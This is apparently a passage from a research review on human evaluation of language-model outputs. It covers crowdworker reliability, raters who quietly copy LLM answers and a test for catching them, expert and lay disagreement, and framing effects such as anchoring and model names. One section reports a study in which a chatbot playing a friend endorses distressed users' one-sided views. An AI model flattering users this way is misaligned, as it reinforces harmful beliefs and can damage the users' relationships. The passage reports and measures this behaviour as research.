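Schmidtová and colleagues conclude that crowdworkers are unsuitable for tasks that combine long texts with potentially subjective judgements. The earlier results suggest that crowdworkers are more useful for short texts and simple questions, if researchers check their work.

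### Screening workers in advance

Few researchers report such checks. Dai and colleagues cite a 2022 count in which 7 of 71 papers with human evaluations of summaries described any quality control.

Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, tried to find reliable workers before the real task began. They trained 200 people on Mechanical Turk and tested them with 18 yes-or-no judgements, covering six criteria for each of three summaries. Sixty-two people failed an attention check, and only 26 made no more than one mistake. Those 26 could then score 40 more summaries as a test of stamina, and 12 of them finished.

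Eight of the 12 completed a new task, in which they scored from 1 to 5 how much of the information in one summary also appeared in another. Their alpha was 0.53, compared with 0.08 for 276 unscreened workers. The unscreened workers' alpha hardly rose when the analysis included only those who had completed at least three tasks and spent long enough to have read the texts.

The screened workers agreed with one another, but they may not have been right. On a sample of 50 questions, their scores correlated at only 0.03 with experts' scores. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.61 to 0.65, about as wide as one would expect from ten items, so the true correlation could be negative or fairly high.

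The experts were not a reliable standard either, since their alpha on these questions was 0.52. Three researchers scored the same 40 summaries as the workers in the stamina test. No pair of researchers had a kappa above 0.27, while the best pair of workers reached 0.55. Both groups were judging how well a summary captured the most important information, which is quite subjective.

Zhang, Mille and colleagues also tried a statistical filter that estimates each worker's competence from the answers alone. At its strictest setting, the filter raised the alpha of the unscreened workers to 0.75 but left answers for only 18 of the 30 tasks, with 1.2 workers per task on average. Selecting workers for agreement, as this filter does, provides little evidence that their answers are accurate.

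Even careful screening doesn't guarantee a stable result. Gehrmann and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which the same evaluation on Mechanical Turk gave different results on different days of the week.

### When several non-experts can replace an expert

The main argument for crowdworkers is that combining many imperfect judgements can produce a good one. In 2008, Snow and colleagues found that the pooled judgements of non-experts could match expert quality on several language tasks (cited in Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026, *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*). This finding helped make crowdsourcing standard in the field.

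Pooling judgments works well if each person is right more often than wrong and people make different mistakes. Suppose each crowdworker in LongEval's test had a 62% chance of judging any clause correctly, independently of the others. A majority vote of three would be right 68% of the time, and about 27 crowdworkers would be needed to match the freelancers' 90%.

Even that is optimistic, because it assumes that all clauses are equally hard. If they were, workers like these would have a kappa of about 0.06, but the actual figure was 0.15, so some clauses must have been harder than others. If most people get a clause wrong, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

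Pooling ratings also helped less than expected in the screening study. When Zhang, Mille and colleagues divided unscreened workers into groups of five and used each group's median score, alpha rose from 0.08 to 0.19. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts 0.30 for averages of five, though medians are usually somewhat noisier than averages.

Iskender, Polzehl and Möller (2020), in *Best Practices for Crowd-based Evaluation of German Summarization*, found that enough crowdworkers can produce results comparable to those of experts. Their list of suitable criteria is long:

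- overall quality
- grammaticality
- referential clarity (whether it is clear what pronouns and names refer to)
- focus
- structure and coherence
- usefulness of the summary
- informativeness

According to *Towards Human-Free Automatic Quality Evaluation of German Summarization* (2021), the data consist of 50 summaries, each scored by 24 crowdworkers and two linguistic experts. Iskender and colleagues' list omits two of the nine criteria in the data: whether the summary avoids repetition and whether the original text was useful.

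This result is compatible with the poor ones from SummEval and LongEval. Averaging ratings from 24 people gives a much less noisy score than averaging five, as SummEval did. The German summaries were also made up of passages taken from the source, so they were unlikely to contain invented facts, and none of the nine criteria covered factual accuracy. The study therefore supports using crowdworkers to judge how well a summary reads and how much it covers, but not to find factual errors.

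### Criteria that depend on the source text

Raters can judge grammar, fluency and coherence from the summary alone, but they have to check the source to judge factual consistency and know what it contains to judge relevance.

The science fiction stories in LongEval averaged 5,194 words and their summaries 227. At 130 words a minute, the reading speed that Zhang, Mille and colleagues assumed, a story takes about 40 minutes to read and its summary less than two. A worker who is paid per summary can therefore earn far more by skipping the story. That worker can still judge the summary's grammar, but can judge its accuracy only by how plausible it sounds, as the three raters in the library example did.

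Crowdworkers can make some judgements that require the source. In the German study, they read the source before scoring usefulness and informativeness, both of which are on Iskender and colleagues' list. But raters may need only a general grasp of a text to judge how much of it a summary covers, while they can spot a swapped name only by finding the right sentence in the source.

Some researchers save raters time by showing them a short reference summary, usually written by a person, instead of the source. Correct facts that the reference omits can then look invented. The reference may also be poor. SummEval's experts rated the reference summaries 4.47 out of 5 for consistency on average, while most automatic systems scored above 4.8. Some references contained links and teasers for other articles, so a rater who trusted the reference might penalise a better summary for omitting them.

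### Raters who use language models

Crowdworkers can now ask a language model to read the source for them. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on two platforms in the summer of 2025. They flagged 8% of 50 participants on Prolific and 84% of 49 on Mechanical Turk for repeatedly pasting in outside text or admitting to using AI. Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed researchers, and of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed answers from language models.

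Both studies concern written answers, and people may behave differently when they only have to click on a score. In Xu and Malkin's survey, 67% of the flagged participants answered a multiple-choice comprehension question correctly, compared with 91% of the others. Current language models answered the question easily, so Xu and Malkin suspect that many flagged participants answered it themselves without paying attention. If raters behave the same way, those who paste text into a comment box may also be scoring carelessly, which would lower agreement.

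If raters copy their scores from a language model, however, agreement is likely to rise. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) found very high agreement between repeated answers from the same model, even with settings meant to encourage variety. Suppose two raters agree on 95% of comparisons when both copy a model, and on 65% otherwise. If 60% of raters copy the model, overall agreement rises from 65% to 76%, even though fewer raters are making their own judgements.

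Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured the effect of openly offering suggestions. They asked 410 crowdworkers to label the themes in conversations, mainly about health and vaccines, and showed some of them labels from a language model. A majority of five workers chose 40% of GPT-4's labels without suggestions and between 81% and 87% with them. The share that all five chose rose from 8% to as much as 38%.

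Showing workers GPT-4's suggestions also made GPT-4 look better. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, was 0.47 when Schroeder and colleagues compared it with unaided workers and 0.79 with workers who had seen its suggestions. The same could happen when researchers validate an automatic judge against raters who secretly use a similar model.

Ordinary quality checks may even favour crowdworkers who copy a language model's answers. In the hotel study, two models, Gemma 3 and o3-mini, passed the attention check. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), language models agreed with human coders more closely than 165 American crowdworkers did.

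Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a test that works without any written text. The researcher first gets a language model to label the same items, then calculates for each rater:

score = agreement with other raters on the same item − agreement with other raters on different items

The calculation compares only items that the model labeled the same way. Suppose the model prefers the left-hand answer in 100 comparisons. A rater who copies the model always chooses the left-hand answer, so another rater will agree with them about equally often whether their choices come from the same comparison or different ones, and the score is about zero. Two attentive raters will tend to choose the right-hand answer in some of the same comparisons, which gives them a positive score.

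Zhang, Pang and colleagues tested this by replacing some raters in real datasets with simulated cheats who either copied GPT-4 or clicked carelessly. For comparisons of chatbot answers, a randomly chosen real rater scored higher than a randomly chosen cheat 85% of the time. When the score was plain agreement, the real rater scored higher only 65% of the time.

The method works best when the researcher's labels come from the same model that the cheats use. It can give low scores to honest raters, for instance if their items were especially difficult. It also can't reliably catch people who form their own opinion and then adjust it after seeing the model's answer, as the workers in Schroeder and colleagues' study may have done.

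## Domain experts, developers and ordinary users judging chatbots

Judgements of chatbots often can't be checked against a source, the way a judgement of a summary's accuracy can be checked against the original article. A patient and a doctor may rate the same advice differently because the patient knows whether it fits their life and the doctor knows what happens to most people who follow it. Studies that compare such groups have to separate these differences in point of view from ordinary noise in the ratings.

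### Four groups judge the same conversations

In *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation*, Finch, Finch and Choi (2024) compared four groups of raters, using the 400 conversations between students and four chatbots that they had earlier used to compare rating methods. The groups were the students who had held the conversations, other students who only read them, crowdworkers with a good record, and developers of a university chatbot who had not worked on any of the four chatbots being rated. All raters had the same instructions and gave both ratings and choices on the same eight criteria.

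| Group | Raters | Conversations rated | Average gap between chatbots, ratings | Pairs compared | Average gap between chatbots, choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students who chatted | 46 | 400 | 0.35 | 200 | 0.39 |
| Outside students | 8 | 228 | 0.38 | 193 | 0.29 |
| Crowdworkers | 32 | 400 | 0.39 | 192 | 0.27 |
| Developers | 3 | 177 | 0.61 | 72 | 0.67 |

For ratings, the gap is the difference between two chatbots' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. For choices, the gap is a similar measure based on win rates. The table shows each measure averaged over all criteria and pairs of chatbots.

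People from different groups often disagreed about individual conversations, with Krippendorff's alpha between groups averaging between 0.2 and 0.3 in both formats. But people within a group did not always agree much better. For ratings, alpha averaged 0.26 among the outside students, 0.28 among the crowdworkers and 0.19 between the two groups. The similarity measure proposed by Wong and colleagues is therefore 0.19 / √(0.26 × 0.28), or about 0.7, where 1 would mean that the groups are interchangeable. This suggests that most of the disagreement between these two groups is disagreement between individuals that also occurs within each group.

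Agreement between groups on the differences between chatbots matters more for comparing systems. When students and crowdworkers rated the chatbots, the gaps they saw rarely differed by more than 0.2 from group to group. Sampling noise alone would produce differences of around 0.15, so these groups were close to interchangeable. Choices varied more between groups, so Finch and colleagues recommend Likert ratings. Part of the advantage may come from having more data, because three of the four groups made at most half as many choices as ratings.

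The developers saw the largest gaps on every criterion except consistency, in both formats. Finch and colleagues suggest that developers gave more extreme scores where they disagreed with others. But developers' ratings were also less noisy, with an average alpha of 0.50, which reduces the standard deviation and so increases the gap. If the crowdworkers' ratings had as little noise, their gap of 0.39 would have been about 0.52, much closer to the developers' 0.61. Lower noise can't explain the grammar ratings, where the developers saw by far the largest gap (1.10, against at most 0.58 in other groups) but hardly agreed with one another (alpha 0.16).

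The study had only three developers, all from one project, so one person's views on grammar could account for much of that result. The eight outside students are also too few to represent students in general. The study is good reason to follow Finch and colleagues' advice not to use developers as stand-ins for the public, but it can't show that expertise in general makes people see larger differences.

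Taking part in a conversation may also change what people notice. Students who had chatted with the chatbots rated them almost equally consistent (a gap of 0.13), while the two outside groups that weren't developers saw gaps of 0.32 and 0.39. Finch and colleagues think participants' own reactions affect their judgement, and recommend outside raters for the more objective criteria. Someone busy replying may also miss a contradiction that a reader is looking for.

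Different groups of raters can still rank chatbots similarly when the chatbots differ a lot. Finch and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Ram and colleagues of 15 chatbots on Amazon's Alexa, in which users' average quality ratings correlated at 0.93 with Amazon employees' average ratings of engagement and coherence.

### Comfort and agreement in emotional support

Suppose someone writes that a friend cancelled dinner because she doesn't care about them. A chatbot can comfort the writer (Soothe), suggest another explanation (Reframe) or agree that the friend doesn't care (Endorse). Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) use these categories in *What Users Cannot See*. They had GPT-5.6 answer about 3,000 Reddit posts in three ways: without special instructions, as a close friend and as a therapist. According to two language-model judges, both roles increased soothing, but the friend role also endorsed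 more and reframed less, while the therapist role endorsed less and reframed more.

Two people trained in counselling then coded 60 of the answers. 94 American adults recruited on Prolific judged those 60 and 30 others, with about three people rating each answer. The second and third columns below show how well individuals agreed within each group, measured by quadratic-weighted kappa for the experts and the intraclass correlation for the lay raters. The two coefficients are similar enough to compare.

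| | Two experts | Two lay raters | Lay average against expert average | Most that noise would allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soothe | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Reframe | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Endorse | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.41 | 0.34 |

The last column estimates the upper limit on agreement between the average of three lay raters and the average of two experts. It is the square root of the product of the two averages' reliabilities, which are calculated with the Spearman-Brown formula. For Endorse, agreement was slightly above the limit, which is possible because all these figures are rough estimates. Individual lay raters were very noisy about endorsement, but there is no sign that they were judging something different from the experts. Averaging about 27 lay raters per answer would raise reliability to 0.70. For Soothe and Reframe, agreement fell well short of the limit, which leaves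 more room for a real difference between lay raters and experts.

Chi and colleagues emphasise that lay raters missed many cases of endorsement. A majority of them detected only 18 of the 30 cases that both experts had marked, or 60%. But their false alarms matter too:

| | Lay majority said yes when both experts did | Lay majority said yes when neither expert did |
|---|---|---|
| Soothe | 86% | 41% |
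| Reframe | 67% | 20% |
| Endorse | 60% | 14% |

The difference between the two columns is 45 to 47 points for all three behaviours. Lay raters therefore distinguished answers with and without endorsement about as well as they did for comfort and reframing, but they were more reluctant to mark endorsement as present. A designer who wants to catch more of it could lower the threshold, for instance by checking every answer that even one lay rater marks.

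The lay raters found the friend's and therapist's answers about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. Chi and colleagues correctly conclude that helpfulness ratings can hide behaviour that reinforces a distressed person's view of events. But this doesn't show that the lay raters were wrong about helpfulness, because the experts coded behaviours and did not rate helpfulness, and nobody measured how any answer affected the person who received it. Agreeing can also be the right response, as Chi and colleagues acknowledge, for example when someone has been treated unfairly.

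### Lifestyle advice for people with cancer

In *COACH meets QUORUM*, Ng, van Dijk and colleagues (2026) studied a Dutch diary app for people living with the effects of cancer. A language model in the app gives lifestyle advice based on the user's entries and a cancer information website. Nineteen users rated advice written for their own situation, six information specialists from the website rated 50 other answers, and two of the researchers checked individual statements in ten answers.

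The experts rated the tone lower than the users did, with an average of 3.73 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 4.32. About a quarter of the experts' comments raised concerns about tone and language, such as advice that was condescending or unsympathetic, and 22 of their 79 comments said that the Dutch was too difficult. The users found the language easy to follow. The two groups judged different answers, so the gap in ratings is only approximate, but each of the six experts had an average below that of the users.

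Both groups may have been right. The experts deal with a wide range of patients, while Ng and colleagues suspect that the app's users are better educated than most. One user explained that advice to seek support from friends and family was unsuitable because social activities were exhausting. An expert who didn't know this could easily approve of the advice.

The experts disagreed with each other about tone, with an alpha of 0.15. Alpha for correctness was 0.60, but this probably overstates their agreement. The number of answers each expert judged suggests that they worked mostly in fixed pairs, and the pairs' average correctness scores were about 4.5, 4.0 and 3.0. If one pair was stricter than the others, alpha counts its strictness as a difference between answers. As with Betty's judges, we can't tell from fixed pairs whether one pair was stricter or its answers were worse.

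The researchers found problems that the other two groups' scores did not reflect. About 21% of the claims about users' diaries did not match the data. They could not trace 22% of the advice to the website, or 11% when they allowed harmless additions such as examples of protein-rich food. The experts couldn't have noticed the diary errors, because privacy rules kept them from seeing the diaries. The users could have checked, but probably few people compare a paragraph about their sleep with three weeks of entries.

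### How often professionals agree

Even members of one profession often disagree about the same answer. HealthBench is a set of medical conversations that OpenAI uses to test language models. Physicians decided whether answers met particular criteria, such as telling the user to seek emergency care. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these decisions by 186 physicians. In nearly all cases, two physicians judged the same answer on the same criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

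Physicians agreed about 78% of the time, but they marked 77% of the criteria as met, so much of that agreement could occur by chance, and kappa is only about 0.38. When one physician said that an answer failed a criterion, another agreed only about half the time. HealthBench reports lower agreement between physicians, 55% to 75%, because it gives failures and passes equal weight.

Differences in leniency between physicians account for only 2.4% of the variance in their decisions, so they are not the main cause of disagreement. The choice of criterion accounts for 15.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the other 81.8% to noise specific to each case, but their statistical model has no term for the answer, so this remainder also includes real differences between good and bad answers. Given how often the physicians disagreed, about a fifth of the total variance must come from differences between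 answers that the physicians agreed on. Disagreement is still the largest part, at around 60%.

Physicians disagree partly because information is missing. They disagreed in 28% of cases where the user's request was ambiguous or lacked context, but in only 13% where the medicine itself was uncertain, the same rate as where nothing was uncertain. More context in the test conversations might therefore reduce disagreement, although this factor explains only about 3% of the variation. Physicians also disagree about borderline answers. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical test in which two groups of physicians made 82,500 matching decisions, low agreement often involved plausible answers that left important points implicit, such as when to seek emergency care.

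Agreement is similar in other professions. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals in 44 occupations compared documents and other work by language models with work by human experts, without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, and two experts agreed 71% of the time. An automatic grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time.

When two experts agree 71% of the time, the highest score an automatic judge can reach depends on how expert disagreement is distributed, and it can be above 71%. If experts always agree on 42% of the pairs and split evenly on the rest, two experts agree 71% of the time, and no judge can match a randomly chosen expert more often than that. If instead, in every pair, about 82% of experts prefer the same answer, two experts still agree about 71% of the time (0.82² + 0.18²), but a judge that always picks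 the majority's choice matches a random expert about 82% of the time.

| | Two professionals agree | Best possible match with one professional |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 71% | Between 71% and 82% |
| HealthBench | 78% | Between 78% and 87% |

An automatic judge can therefore agree with experts more often than the experts agree with each other. In the second case, the GDPval grader's 66% would mean that it matched the majority's choice about 75% of the time, while a single expert does so 82% of the time. Collecting several opinions on a sample of pairs would show which case is closer to the truth.

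This limit applies to single judgements. Patwardhan and colleagues collected nine comparisons per task for each model across 220 tasks, which is enough to measure a model's win rate fairly precisely. But disagreement, like careless voting, pulls win rates towards 50%. A model whose work is better in 70% of tasks will win only about 63% of comparisons if each expert recognises the better work 82% of the time.

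### When a model knows more than its raters

On some questions where a model and an expert disagree, the expert is now more often wrong, although such disagreement has so far counted against the model. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave language models 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a leading specialist up to a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49. The researchers had at first marked several of those 49 answers wrong, but when they consulted the physicists who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the physicists' own solutions. The model's answer matched the corrected solution in every one of these cases.

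Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) found the same thing on a larger scale in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* Physicists reviewed questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently got wrong on every attempt. On three tests drawn from public sources, they attributed 148 of 152 cases to faulty questions, reference solutions or grading, and four to the model. On the physics questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test written by experts, the model's score rose from 47% to 79%, although the second figure covers only 116 of the original 202 questions.

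Reviewing only the answers marked wrong can only raise a model's score, because it never finds cases where the model and the reference solution share a mistake. This is a minor concern for the unpublished calculations, whose numerical answers are very hard to guess. It is more serious for questions from public sources, which a model may have seen in training along with their faulty solutions.

A calculation shows why reviews like these have become necessary. If a reference solution is right 90% of the time, a model is right 98% of the time, and their errors are independent, then the model is right in about 83% of the cases where the two differ.

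In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. No one can check the answer by redoing a calculation, as they could in physics. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored 135 proposals written by a language model. Four people judged each proposal, discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then compared each person's preferences with those of the other pair, so that people who had persuaded each other did not count as agreeing.

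Researchers agreed 53% of the time before the discussion, which is hardly better than chance. The discussion did not raise overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement among judgements made with strong confidence rose from 59% to 68%, but each of those two figures rests on fewer than 80 comparisons, so the rise could be due to chance.

For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored the proposals at least two points apart on a 5-point scale. Other researchers' scores matched that researcher's judgment an estimated 77% of the time, or 83% for the 50 pairs where someone else had scored both proposals. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time. Human agreement would be much lower for random pairs of proposals, because the test pairs were chosen for being clear.

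Some disagreements came from haste. Researchers had about six minutes to read and score each proposal and four to discuss it, which a commenter on a LessWrong post about *TASTE* said was too little to form a considered opinion. In 17% of disagreements, one researcher had misread the text. Other causes would remain even with more time. In 23% of disagreements, the researchers had different expectations about what would work, and in 21% they weighted qualities such as importance and novelty differently.

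Fable 5's errors also suggest that it applied a different criterion. It matched 69% of the labels when the two proposals answered different research questions, so it must have done very badly on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. The researchers had been told not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but models often focused on this even when they were given the same instruction.

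The test measures how well a model predicts these researchers' preferences, so a model with better judgement than theirs would lose points whenever it disagreed with them, just as GPT-6 Astra lost points until the physicists rechecked their work. Identifying such a model would require carrying out some of the research and seeing which proposals led to useful results.

### When user preference is the right target

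User preference is the right standard for qualities that users can observe and that matter mainly because users care about them, such as tone, length and whether advice fits their circumstances. The cancer specialists' lower scores for tone are a useful warning that patients who don't use the app might dislike it, but the users' own ratings should take precedence for advice written for them. Which users give the ratings matters as much as whether users or experts give them, and testing the app on patients with less education would show whether the warning is justified.

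User preference is a poor target when an answer's main effects are hidden from the user or come later. A user can't tell from a summary alone whether it is accurate, and crowdworkers often miss errors even when they have the source. A confident style can make the errors harder to notice. User preference is also a poor target when an answer could harm other people, because someone who enjoys hearing that a quarrel was entirely the other person's fault can't easily judge how that answer affects the friendship.

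Experts judge such effects better only if they know about them. A physician can usually tell whether advice contradicts medical guidelines, but a counsellor who identifies endorsement in an answer still has to guess whether it will harm the reader. Following users for several weeks would provide better evidence than either group's ratings.

Many products need more than one kind of judgement. For the diary app, users can say whether the advice suits them, specialists can check its medical content, and someone with access to the diaries can check the claims about sleep and mood. These results should stay separate, because averaging them could hide dangerous advice that users like.

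## How the framing of the task changes judgements

Even raters well suited to a task may judge the same output differently when researchers frame the task differently. Task framing is everything researchers tell or show a rater apart from the content of the output, including the question, any description of the system and how the text appears on screen.

Framing can bias a judgement, but it can also change what the judgement measures. Raters who have read the library article might choose summary B more often when asked "Which is more accurate?" than when asked "Which is better?" Neither result is biased, because the questions are different. But if the question stays the same and more raters call summary A accurate after hearing that it comes from a famous model, the name has biased them, since it has no bearing on what the council decided.

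### Rewording a comparison question

Li, Weston and Roller (2019), in *ACUTE-EVAL*, tested 13 wordings of questions for comparing chatbots. Crowdworkers read two conversations side by side, one between two people and one between a person and a weak chatbot that tended to repeat itself. They then picked a speaker. For four questions about which speaker was more interesting, the share of workers who gave the more common answer ranged from 70% to 87%:

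| Question | Agreement |
|---|---|
| A wording that made workers call one speaker interesting and the other boring | 86.7% |
| "Which speaker is more interesting to talk to?" | 81.5% |
| "Who would you rather talk to for fun?" | 70.8% |
| "Which speaker is more boring to talk to?" | 69.6% |

Li and colleagues kept the wording with the highest agreement for each criterion and encouraged others to use it. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) reused their wordings exactly. Mehri, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog*, cite the experiment as showing that phrasing affects how sensitive a study is.

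The experiment is too small to show that the wording changed agreement. Each wording had about 20 answers, all about the same pair of conversations. If the true agreement rate were 77% for all four wordings, the highest and lowest results would differ by about 19 percentage points on average through chance alone, which is more than the 17 points observed.

High agreement on an easy pair also doesn't mean a question can separate two similar chatbots. The best wording here may have been the one that drew the most attention to the repetition. A better test would use each wording on the same two closely matched chatbots. If a new wording raised the better chatbot's win rate from 55% to 60%, a study would need about 190 judgements instead of 780 to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the chatbots. Li and colleagues warn that high agreement doesn't guarantee workers understood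 a question as intended.

Their later comparisons show more clearly how a question can change what a study measures. Two chatbots picked their replies from an existing stock, and only one of them could use Wikipedia. Each was compared with a third chatbot that wrote its own replies with help from Wikipedia.

| Chatbot | Wins when the question was about engagement | Wins when the question was about knowledge |
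|---|---|---|
| With Wikipedia | 63% | 70% |
| Without Wikipedia | 64% | 54% |

Wikipedia made almost no difference to how engaging the chatbot seemed, but improved how knowledgeable it seemed by 16 points. Both results can be right, and a developer who asked raters only about engagement would have missed the benefit.

### A reference answer worth 100 points

Numbers can also frame a question through anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a figure one has just seen. In *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020) suspected that anchoring to the standard answer's score of 100 might explain some of RankME's greater consistency.

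Seventy-seven crowdworkers scored replies from three early chatbots for readability and coherence, using any numbers they liked. About half also saw a reference reply, which was taken from the original conversation and given a score of 100 on both criteria. Some workers rated both criteria on one screen, and others rated them one at a time. Consistency in the table is an intraclass correlation.

| | Average score | Consistency, readability | Consistency, coherence |
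|---|---|---|---|
| Both questions together, no reference | 58.9 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Both questions together, with reference | 72.9 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| One question at a time, no reference | 61.3 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| One question at a time, with reference | 69.0 | 0.84 | 0.73 |

The reference moved the average score about a third of the way towards 100 when both questions were on one screen, and about a fifth of the way when they appeared one at a time. Consistency rose in three of the four comparisons.

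Anchoring is a plausible explanation, but the reference also showed workers what the numbers meant. Without it, each worker had to invent a scale, so some of the extra consistency is probably a real improvement in measurement. The text of the reference reply may also have helped workers judge coherence. Santhanam and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the number from that of the text. Showing the same reply with a score of 100 to some workers and 50 to others would separate the two effects.

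The shift matters little for ranking chatbots if it affects them all the same way. If every score moved a third of the way towards 100, the gaps between chatbots would shrink by a third but their ranking would stay the same. But the shift would mislead a researcher who compared these scores with scores from a study without a reference, or who took 73 as an absolute grade.

### What people say they want and what they reward

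The qualities people say they value in general can differ from those they reward when rating particular answers. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared the two for 1,396 participants in PRISM, the dataset that Ghafouri and colleagues searched for inconsistent ratings. Before talking to any model, the participants marked on a scale how important qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety were to them. They then rated 29,347 answers to their opening messages.

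Length had the strongest link with ratings of the 12 text features analysed, although the survey did not mention it. Among answers to the same message, an answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher on the 100-point scale, after adjusting for the model that wrote it and the other text features. Lists and headings were associated with higher scores, and refusals or disclaimers with lower ones.

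People may still have accurately reported what they value. Longer answers may have more of the qualities in the survey, since the median answer had only 57 words and a longer one could easily contain more information. Participants did tend to find longer answers more factual and informative. The data are observational, so they can't show whether the length or the extra content raised the scores.

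Chen and colleagues also tested whether people who gave a quality higher priority rewarded it more. The average effect was 0.93 rating points when they measured the quality by other participants' opinions of the model that wrote the answer, but only 0.08 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, when they used simple features of the text. Those features were crude; for "factual and informative", for instance, they counted figures and capitalised words per 100 words, which had almost no link with how factual an answer seemed to participants.

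Comments about a specific feature were more informative about how people judged that feature. People who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings. But using these comments raised the accuracy of predictions about which answer a person would prefer by only 0.13 percentage points, from 65.8%. A developer who wants to know how long answers should be would probably learn more by asking people about length than by asking how much they value helpfulness, but neither question would help much in predicting an individual's next choice.

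### The same model under a better name

Raters may also have beliefs about a system before they rate it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (July 2026), Morabito, McDonald and colleagues tested how much a description of a model matters when people use the model themselves. They gave each of 162 American crowdworkers one of six models, three from OpenAI's GPT family and three from Anthropic's Claude family.

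Each participant first saw a page with a model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. For a third of participants, the page described the model they would use. For another third, it described a stronger model from the same family (oversold), and for the rest, a weaker one (undersold). Someone using GPT-3.5 might therefore think it was GPT-5. Participants had to pass a short test about the page before they began.

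| Average rating before use | Oversold | Accurate | Undersold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness and ease of use, 1 to 5 | 4.21 | 4.05 | 3.96 |
| Perceived intelligence, 1 to 7 | 5.46 | 5.33 | 4.79 |

Participants then worked with the model to reproduce a target picture, write a message applying for a sales job and invent funny phrases to fit sets of letters. Afterwards, users to whom the model had been oversold lowered their ratings and those to whom it had been undersold raised theirs, so the gap between the two groups narrowed but did not close.

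The gap that remained after use is surprising because oversold users generally had weaker models. They could never have the strongest model in a family and two thirds had the weakest, while undersold users could never have the weakest and two thirds had the strongest. If people had rated only what they experienced, undersold users should have given the higher ratings. However, Morabito and colleagues don't test whether the gap after use was larger than chance would produce.

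Each step up in the model's real capability raised the quality of the finished work, as scored by GPT-5, by 0.44 standard deviations (p = 0.0006). Each step up in its described capability was associated with a rise of 0.14, which was not significant (p = 0.28). That p-value implies a 95% interval from about −0.11 to 0.38, so the result is still consistent with a moderate benefit from a flattering description.

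Morabito and colleagues also found that the quality of the work did not predict how users' impressions changed. Whether the model had met users' expectations did predict it, as did whether they had become more confident in working with it. They conclude that experience rather than output drives impressions. But their measure of quality was noisy, which makes correlations harder to detect. GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.30 with the average of three human raters. The human raters' scores correlated with one another at about the same level, which they take as a sign that GPT-5 did as well as a person. But the scores of a fourth, similar rater would correlate at about 0.41 with the average of the three, so GPT-5 did somewhat worse than a human rater.

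Some of the difference in ratings may reflect different conversations rather than bias, because the description changed how people used the model. On the letter task, users given the overselling description sent more and shorter messages, and their final phrases stayed closer to the model's wording. Users given the underselling description sent fewer, longer messages that built on the model's suggestions. This pattern was clear only on the letter task, which was the most open-ended but also always came last.

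### Named models and blind votes

Morabito and colleagues extend their conclusion to public leaderboards, arguing that the preference data behind them measure expectations at least as much as the models themselves. Their experiment doesn't support this for blind votes, because each participant used only one system, knew its supposed name, and rated it as a whole. Arena hides the names of the two models until after the vote. A voter's high expectations of chatbots in general apply to both answers, so they largely cancel out.

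The result applies much better to satisfaction surveys, product reviews and ratings inside an app, where people know what they are using. Morabito and colleagues say that evaluations based on users' judgements should hide the model's identity or measure what users expected. They add that hiding the identity works only if users can't recognise a model from its answers.

Recognition could affect rankings even if few voters recognise a model. Suppose two models are equally good, but 10% of voters recognise one of them and always choose it. That model would win 55% of votes and lead by 35 Elo points, five times the gap between first and second place on Arena in November 2026. A direct test would be to show voters the same pairs of answers with hidden names, true names and swapped names. Comparing votes under true and swapped names would measure the effect of reputation, and comparing true with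 hidden names would measure how much of that effect blinding removes.

People also rate text lower when it is labelled as AI, regardless of its quality, according to a 2025 study by Zhu and colleagues that Morabito and colleagues cite. This effect should cancel out when raters compare two models, but it would put models at a disadvantage against human writers. The professionals in GDPval avoided the problem because they did not know which work came from a model.

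Whether it is a bias to rate a text lower because a machine wrote it depends on the criterion. A summary's accuracy doesn't depend on who wrote it, so a lower accuracy rating for that reason is a bias. But someone who receives a letter of condolence may reasonably care whether a friend wrote it, and a rating made without knowing the author would leave out part of what the recipient values.

### The same text, streamed or shown at once

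Raters can still see other differences between models when the names are hidden. Chatbots normally stream their answers, which means the text appears on screen as the model writes it. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, November 2026), by the researchers who had analysed the PRISM survey, reports a natural experiment on streaming. It uses votes from compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare two anonymous models.

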